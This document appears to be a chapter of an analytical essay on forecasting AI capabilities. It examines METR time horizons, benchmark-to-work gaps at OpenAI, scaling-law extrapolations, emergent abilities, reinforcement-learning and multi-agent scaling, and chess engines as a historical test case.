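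METR's time horizon does have a unit, which is hours of human work. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do software tasks, times them, and takes an average of the successful attempts as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to match its results. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and each doubling of length halves its odds. It then succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and on 80 percent of half-hour tasks. The same AI therefore has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes.

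| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR has since added much longer tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is the source of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

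METR warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean that an AI works for eight hours or can do a day of a professional's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. The tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the answers. AI does worse on messier tasks, and its results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using the automatic score. The chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

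Long tasks were also scarce until the November update. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had timed humans on only five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

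The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis. This is because an error common to all tasks moves every point up or down together without changing the slope of the trend. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

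Nguyen and Fithian found, however, that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and so equal steps along the line.

### Small errors after three years

Naam reports a rule of thumb for converting ECI scores into time horizons, in which the 80 percent horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise 42 points in three years, which corresponds to 8.4 doublings. A forecast can start from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leading model of early 2026, which had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours.

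| ECI points per doubling | Growth in three years | Four hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,450-fold | nearly three working years |
| 5 | 340-fold | about eight working months |
| 6 | 128-fold | about three working months |

An error of one point in the exchange rate changes the forecast by a factor of roughly three or four. Over a single year, the three rates give 11-fold, 7-fold and 5-fold growth, so plans based on any of them would be much the same.

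The projection is also uncertain because recent measurements of AI progress give different rates. At OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and five points per doubling, growth over three years is about 920-fold. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives 1,024-fold growth over the same period, while the old doubling time of seven months gives only 35-fold.

The conversion has nevertheless passed one test over a short extrapolation. Before METR's longer tasks appeared, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* likewise gives 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview as launched, a figure that METR's tasks at the time could not check. The later finding of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra suggests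 that both estimates were roughly right, though a different company made that model.

### The curve that levelled off too early

All these calculations assume that growth continues. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

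An inflection point at that date implies a low ceiling, because a sigmoid of this kind is at half its maximum there. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it cannot rise much above four and a half hours. In December, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error, but the analysis did not include that model. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval that started at five hours, above the ceiling.

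The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Most of this advantage comes from Ge and colleagues measuring error in minutes, whereas METR compares the logarithms of the horizons. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two but only by four minutes. A curve that gives GPT-5 ten minutes too many is wrong by only 7 percent, but its squared error in minutes is six times as large. A fit in minutes therefore follows the last few models closely and almost ignores the rest, and the last few happened to lie near a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

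METR had declined to fit a sigmoid for a related reason. When growth has not visibly slowed, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which the first new releases did not refute. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

One forecast splits a language model's ability into base ability, which it has when answering directly, and reasoning, which is what it gains from working through a problem first. The forecast fits a separate sigmoid to each, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough arrives.

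By November 2026 the levelling had not appeared. The best time horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling faster than before. Unless someone defines beforehand what counts as a new breakthrough, the model can fit any result, because a defender could say that one must have happened in the meantime.

The paper also contains a theorem that is useful even if one rejects the forecast. The product of several sigmoids whose inflection points come one after another grows roughly exponentially at first and stops growing only after the last of them. A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from a series of technologies whose individual gains each run out. In the simplified case that the theorem covers, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each technology stops contributing in turn. METR's doubling time has shortened, so a fixed set of such technologies cannot explain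 the trend. New technologies must have started contributing, or something else must have sped up growth.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. Their curves failed, but they were right that the forecasts are fragile.

### A default for trends nobody understands

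Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the episode first in a list of premature forecasts that a trend would level off. The others are the United Nations' repeated projections that the decline in birth rates would ease, and official forecasts that each record year for solar power would be the last. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects to assuming that it will end just when someone happens to be studying it.

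The best way to predict the end is to understand the process, as epidemiologists do when they know how many people are left to infect. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the present trend in AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule becomes

P(lasts at least t more years) = 7/(7 + t).

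The formula assumes that people are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. A seven-year-old trend has at least two more years to run if they are within the first seven-ninths of its life, and the chance of that is 7/9. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that it lasts another ten is 41 percent.

Alexander admits that the starting date is arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it. Counting from the first GPT model, which he dates to 2017, gives an 18 percent chance that the trend will end within two years. The chance rises to 50 percent for someone who thinks a new, faster trend began in 2024. He is also unsure what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI.

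The rule has two further problems. First, people do not look at trends at random moments. They are looking at AI now because it is growing fast, and a trend may attract the most attention late in its life. Second, the rule does not predict whether a trend will break upward or downward. If AI research speeds itself up, the old trend will end, but AI will arrive sooner than that trend implied.

Alexander's examples are all trends that continued after someone forecast their end. But his essay also mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, partly because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. World population left von Foerster's curve for a reason that had equally little to do with the mathematics. Lindy's law is most useful as a check on confidence. Anyone who is 90 percent sure that progress will stop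 within two years, or that it will continue for another twenty, should be able to justify that confidence with some knowledge of the process.

### What a given height on the line means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept that straight-line trends often hold for another year or two. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they object that these trends don't tell people what they want to know. A forecaster might correctly predict a language model's perplexity, which measures how badly it guesses the next word of a text, but nobody could have worked out from that number how well the model would play chess. People have to run the model to find out, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

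Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. A higher score usually means a better model, but ten more points may be a trivial gain in one part of a scale and an enormous one in another. The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Progress since 2024 is roughly linear on the ECI but exponential in hours of human work. Neither is the one true rate of progress, just as an earthquake's size can be given as its energy or its Richter magnitude.

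The objection is strong against forecasts of particular abilities, especially ones that no model yet has, but weaker against forecasts about work that resembles the test. Time horizons were an attempt to answer it, because a reader who knows what a programmer does in a day has some idea of what a one-day horizon means. The accuracy of that idea depends on how closely METR's tasks resemble real ones.

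### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam's comparison of internal records with benchmarks tests this resemblance. In the records, the 80 percent horizon was 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while the ECI implies roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, allows a partial check. It gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The last two rows of this table show the results of applying METR's formula to each pair of figures, using the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

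| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since a fit to two points is crude and Naam had first adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards. From March to October, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Naam's conclusion that real progress is much slower than forecast therefore depends on the choice of 80 percent.

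The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can grow at different rates on OpenAI's tasks because the tasks are so mixed. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run and at 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. If many requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, the average success rate on short tasks stays below 80 percent even as agents complete more of the long ones. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that METR's usual standard of 50 percent is no test of reliability. METR replied that its 80 percent horizons had grown at a similar rate, which seems to hold on its own tasks but not on OpenAI's.

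Part of the gap in level arises because METR timed people who were new to each task. Naam notes that an expert who knew the work might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* suggests that the rest might come from the kind of tasks METR used. They involve no coordination with others and seldom require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

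OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company's first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and relied on estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. This would make the figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, or overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents do well.

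The agents have been useful despite their short horizons. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. But the agents have needed supervision. In the six months before the September report, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

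The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's present rate the benchmark would run about 18 months ahead of real work, and forecasts based on it would be early by that much. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, the delay has no fixed length. Seven months of data from one company cannot settle whether it is widening, especially since the answer differs at 50 percent and at 80 percent.

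METR's November update supports part of Naam's case. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. The steepest trends may therefore be for the kind of work that is easiest to train models to do.

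### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) thinks trends are the wrong tool for predicting abilities that AI does not yet have. He recalls several forecasts that assumed future AI would do more of what AI could already do. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be limited to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, but models that learn from examples soon went beyond that limit. A 2016 table of important AI abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng left out programming, mathematics and question answering.

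In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20 percent of work, automation would be cost-effective for 23 percent of that, and costs there would fall by 15 percent, which comes to about 0.8 percent. Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better versions of the language models of the time, but ten years is long enough for AI to learn kinds of work that it could not do at all in 2024.

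There is no trend to extrapolate for this kind of work, because METR's test produced no useful evaluations and a score of zero doesn't show a rate of improvement.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a machine of a certain size can do anything people do. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about 10⁹ seconds, so 10²⁴ operations of training are enough with a good enough learning algorithm. Training runs for leading AI systems passed that amount around 2023. Since those systems still could not do everything people do, Erdil infers that they lacked such an algorithm.

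Erdil estimates when researchers will find the algorithm by treating evolution as a search and using thermodynamics to calculate that it could have performed at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used up to 10³⁰ in total, and he expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to be found at each tenfold step between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, developers would cover three of the fifteen steps by then, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding it. Erdil halves this to 10 percent because the model may be wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

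The estimate depends on its upper limit, which is the most that evolution could have used and may be more than it needed. Lowering that limit to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20 percent to 30 percent. The estimate also assumes equal chances for each tenfold step, which, much like Lindy's law, reflects a lack of knowledge. The method is better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception but very little time to refine abstract reasoning, so Erdil expected scientific work to be more exposed to automation than economists supposed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit that expectation.

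The method has a gap when applied to superintelligence, because no existing object proves that abilities far beyond human ones are possible with a known amount of resources, as the brain does for human ability.

### How far the lines have held

GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months apart, so comparing them tests the time-horizon trend. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, doubling every seven months leads to about eight hours, and the faster rate that Greenblatt had measured for 2025 leads to about 17 hours. METR's result was about 40 hours. The change of tasks may account for some of the difference, but the seven-month trend, the best known in AI forecasting, was probably too low by a factor of several. It was right that growth would continue and that AI would soon manage tasks of a full working day.

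The forecast missed mainly because the slope of the trend changed. The AI research loop may explain much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, and it is a likely source of further changes. Extending the newer, steeper line assumes that progress will not accelerate further, while bending the line upwards requires a value for r, which extending trends was supposed to make unnecessary.

Judging by past results, it is reasonable to extend a trend by a year or two for the same kind of task, and to expect the predicted horizon to be off by a factor of two to five. Individual models can deviate further from the trend. Within a single family of models, error varies more regularly with size because researchers can hold the training method fixed.

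None of the three trends can be extended to superintelligence. Effective compute can be projected furthest, but nobody knows how compute translates into ability. The ECI ranks systems against one another, and no one can say what score a system would need to outperform a whole research field. Time horizons have a more basic limit, because measuring them requires timing people who can do the task. METR also does not count a task as long if many people could split up the work, so its graph cannot express, as a number of hours, the contest that defines superintelligence, in which a machine competes with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

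## Experiments that predict large models from small ones

Researchers can train a series of models in the same way at different sizes, fit a formula to the results of the small ones, and use it to predict the results of a large one. They then train the large model and measure the error, which is a more direct test than most kinds of AI forecast get.

### A formula for error

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses. A scaling law links the loss to the model's size and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

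L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other letters to their results. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can guess every next word. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer always divides it between size and text in the best way, the formula becomes

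L = E + K/C^(ab/(a+b)),

where K is another constant. If a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above E.

The table compares two such laws, with compute measured in multiples of that used by the smallest run. The left-hand law has E = 1.7, K = 0.8 and an exponent of 0.15, and the right-hand one has E = 1.5, K = 1 and an exponent of 0.1135.

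| Compute | Loss if E = 1.7 | Loss if E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

Someone who had trained only the three smallest models could hardly tell the laws apart. But at a million times the compute, the right-hand law leaves twice as much room for further improvement.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws held when tested on a model with 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. At larger sizes, fits to separate samples of 128 runs per size diverged, mainly because their estimates of E differed. Uncertainty about E can also change which design looks better. Of two ways to arrange a model's layers, one scaled better across all the sizes tested. The extrapolated curves show the other design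 eventually overtaking it if each design has its own E, but not if they share the same E.

Small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Too little tuning may therefore explain some reports that scaling laws fail at small sizes.

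Developers have acted on mistakes of this kind. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text, which wasted computing power. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its small models.

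### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4 in advance

The best-known success came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted the model's results on programming problems from the HumanEval test, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues note that the average result improved smoothly, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

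Predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues believe that loss does determine ability when models train on the same data, and in their experiments models with equal loss scored similarly on several easy tests. Even so, we cannot tell from the loss alone which abilities a model will have, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's chess example.

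### Abilities that seem to jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On many tasks, models up to a certain size scored no better than chance, and larger ones did far better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets credit for a 20-step task only if every step is right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is p²⁰.

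| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of a task while its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping.

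This reply helps explain the jumps but doesn't make them easy to forecast. If someone predicts 95 percent accuracy per step and the true figure is 93, the success rate on a 20-step task is 23 percent instead of 36. On longer tasks, the forecast is off by a larger factor. Forecasters can't always switch to a score that gives partial credit, because in some tasks, such as writing a proof, one wrong step makes the whole result invalid.

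All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) mentions abilities that other researchers call "stubbornly emergent" because changing the scoring method does not remove the jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, even on smooth measures. All-or-nothing scoring also can't explain why larger models sometimes do worse.

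### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

The most careful recent test of task forecasts comes from Apple, where Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula for accuracy, Q, is

−log Q = A/C^α.

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of accuracy, two such increases raise accuracy from 50 percent to 71 percent and then to 84 percent. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero.

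The researchers fitted the formula to training runs that covered a 2,000-fold range of compute, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics, and the other eleven were all within 3. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave an average error of about 4.5 points, because mistakes in the two steps add up.

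The fit leaves out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, so these good results apply only to abilities that small models already show. They also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on ordinary web text, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. They tested how well a simple curve fits existing results, so these counts don't measure how often forecasts of new models fail. Even so, forecasters should check for a smooth curve rather than assume one.

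Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the pattern can depend on the experiment as much as on the task. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Apple's errors were probably smaller in large part because it used a single training method and well-known benchmarks.

More flexible methods can predict more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the records of many earlier models to learn how scores tend to develop. Its average error was 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. It needs the early part of a model's record to predict the rest. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for how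 much text the model receives with each question and reports good predictions across three orders of magnitude of training compute.

### Curves that bend or reverse

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" scaling laws, which join several simple curves with smooth bends. Apple's team tried a version with one bend. It predicted the larger models' scores better than the simple law on six of the 12 benchmarks and worse on the other six, and its average error was slightly higher. The extra flexibility helps describe a bend that has already begun, but the small models' results contain little information about one that comes later.

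A contest in 2022 collected tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was a good decision when a sensible bet happened to lose or a foolish one happened to win. Larger models did worse because they increasingly judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 then got nearly every question right, though extending the downward curve would have predicted a worse score.

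In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in agents trained at Google DeepMind to play Craftax, a video game of exploration and survival. A larger model did better than a smaller one with 10¹⁴ operations of training, worse with three times as much, and better again with ten times as much.

The likely reason is that the agents changed strategy. They first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to find the entrance to a dungeon, which earned more reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent that drops one skill for another has little need for a bigger network, while a smaller model gets more practice for the same amount of compute. The overall trend in their data was smooth enough to hide this reversal.

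### Models trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than learning from text, because an agent's own behaviour determines what it experiences next. Zheng and colleagues still made some of the longest extrapolations of recent years. They used Starpilot, a shooting game, as well as Craftax. They had every pair of trained agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess.

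They fitted a straight line to these ratings for agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. At ten times the largest budget, the predicted ratings were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times that budget, they were about 11 points too high in both games, so an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the real one about 61 percent of the time. The game scores were much harder to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a law of this kind exists for every environment.

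For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the S-shaped curve

R = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (H/C)^s).

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, M is the ceiling, H is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in a training run closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. The uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, was about 2 percentage points.

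The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods became unstable in longer runs, and others that looked best early on had lower ceilings. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a harder test that includes tasks outside the training data. Two formulas, one with a ceiling and one without, fitted the early results almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, but one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

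### Groups of agents

Predicting Genewein and colleagues' route to superintelligence through large collectives would require forecasts about groups, for which there is less evidence. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams did up to 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis and up to 70 percent worse on a planning game. Averaged over all the tasks, teams and single agents performed almost equally well.

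A formula with 20 fitted numbers explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores on combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back. It was much better at choosing between team structures, picking the best of the five in 87 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A forecaster may therefore be able to tell how to organise a team even when they can't predict how well it will do.

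Performance can also decline as a team of agents grows. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which performance on reasoning tasks first rose with team size and then fell sharply, while small models gained nothing from teamwork. Agents that make the same mistakes add little to one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, which a small pilot can estimate, and for some teams the formula implies a fixed limit on that number, however large the team becomes.

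The most successful forecast for a group of AI agents comes from Meta. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that share their results while they work on machine-learning competitions. Its formula predicts the group's rank among human competitors from the number of agents and the time they have. The researchers used an older model to estimate the effect of adding agents, measured a newer model with one and two agents, and predicted the newer model's results with eight. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points. The forecast covered only eight agents with a well-designed shared memory, far fewer than a collective the size of a research field.

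### How far the tests reach

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute that developers use for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. We can use that rate to convert each forecast's range in compute into years.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Orders of magnitude | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000-fold | 4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4's programming score | 1,000-fold | 3 | 5.0 |
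| Games (Zheng and colleagues) | 100-fold | 2 | 3.3 |
| Twelve benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | 6.7-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reward training (Khatri and colleagues) | 2- to 2.8-fold | 0.3–0.4 | 0.5–0.7 |

The last column is generous because it assumes that developers keep the same method for all those years, and they don't. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but the forecast did not indicate that reasoning models would follow, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its first reasoning model, o1, and o3. A single new generation of models can therefore use reinforcement learning compute well beyond the range over which anyone has tested the formula.

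During a takeoff, methods might change much faster. Each new method needs a new scaling law, and its constants can't simply be copied from the old one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues could carry over one constant between two versions of the same model, but had to measure the other two again, and one of those fell by more than 80 percent. Human or AI researchers could still fit a law to each new method and use it to make predictions until the method was replaced. This would help people at the time if they could see the results, but it doesn't help anyone make the forecast today.

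The measures may also fail to capture abilities beyond human level. The percentile rank in *AIRA2* reaches its maximum of 100 when a system beats every human entrant, however narrowly. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text written mostly by people, and nobody knows what loss would correspond to an ability that no writer had. Elo ratings have no upper limit and need no human players, but like the ECI they only compare systems with one another.

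Problems whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs, avoid this difficulty because a correct proof counts even if no person could have found it. Developers could fit a curve to the share of these problems that models of different sizes solve. But on the hardest problems, every model small enough to train as an experiment would score zero, so developers would have no trend to extrapolate.

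## Systems that already surpass people in one field

AI has surpassed the best people at chess and Go, and in 2026 it settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Each of these fields has been through a small version of the transition that Vinge thought would make the future unpredictable. We can check whether anyone predicted how strong the machines would become or what they would do, and whether people could afterwards understand what they had done.

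### A straight line through chess

Chess programs entered human tournaments early, so they earned ratings on the same kind of scale as people. In 1967 Mac Hack, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was rated about 1,400, the level of a modest club player. In 1983 Belle, from Bell Labs, reached 2,250 and became the first machine to earn the title of master. The highest human rating up to then was Bobby Fischer's 2,785. A straight line through the two programs' ratings, which rises about 53 points a year, reaches that level in 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

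An error of four years is small for a forecast made 14 years ahead. Part of it arose because American ratings ran somewhat higher than the international ratings of champions, and correcting for this would move the predicted date later. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a rating of 2,551 in 1988, only 35 points above the line. This third point eases the concern that the other two were chosen in hindsight because they fit.

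The rise in chess programs' ratings also had a known cause. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, had versions of the program play one another and found that searching one half-move deeper added roughly 200 rating points. Programs could search deeper as computers got faster, which was happening at a regular rate. A forecaster in 1983 therefore had a better reason to trust the ratings trend than anyone has to trust the trend in METR's time horizons.

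The trend in chess programs' strength did not show how later programs would play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It often gave up pieces to put pressure on its opponent, gaining from this only many moves later, and it pushed the pawn at the edge of the board much further than was usual. Grandmasters studied its games and adopted some of these ideas.

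### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Alberto argues in *Audience at a Magic Show*, a commentary on AI and mathematics, that chess players learned tricks from engines but could never keep up with them. He adds that even Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, cannot understand what the engine Stockfish does or why. He is right that people cannot keep up, but an experiment with AlphaZero suggests that they can understand engines better than he thinks.

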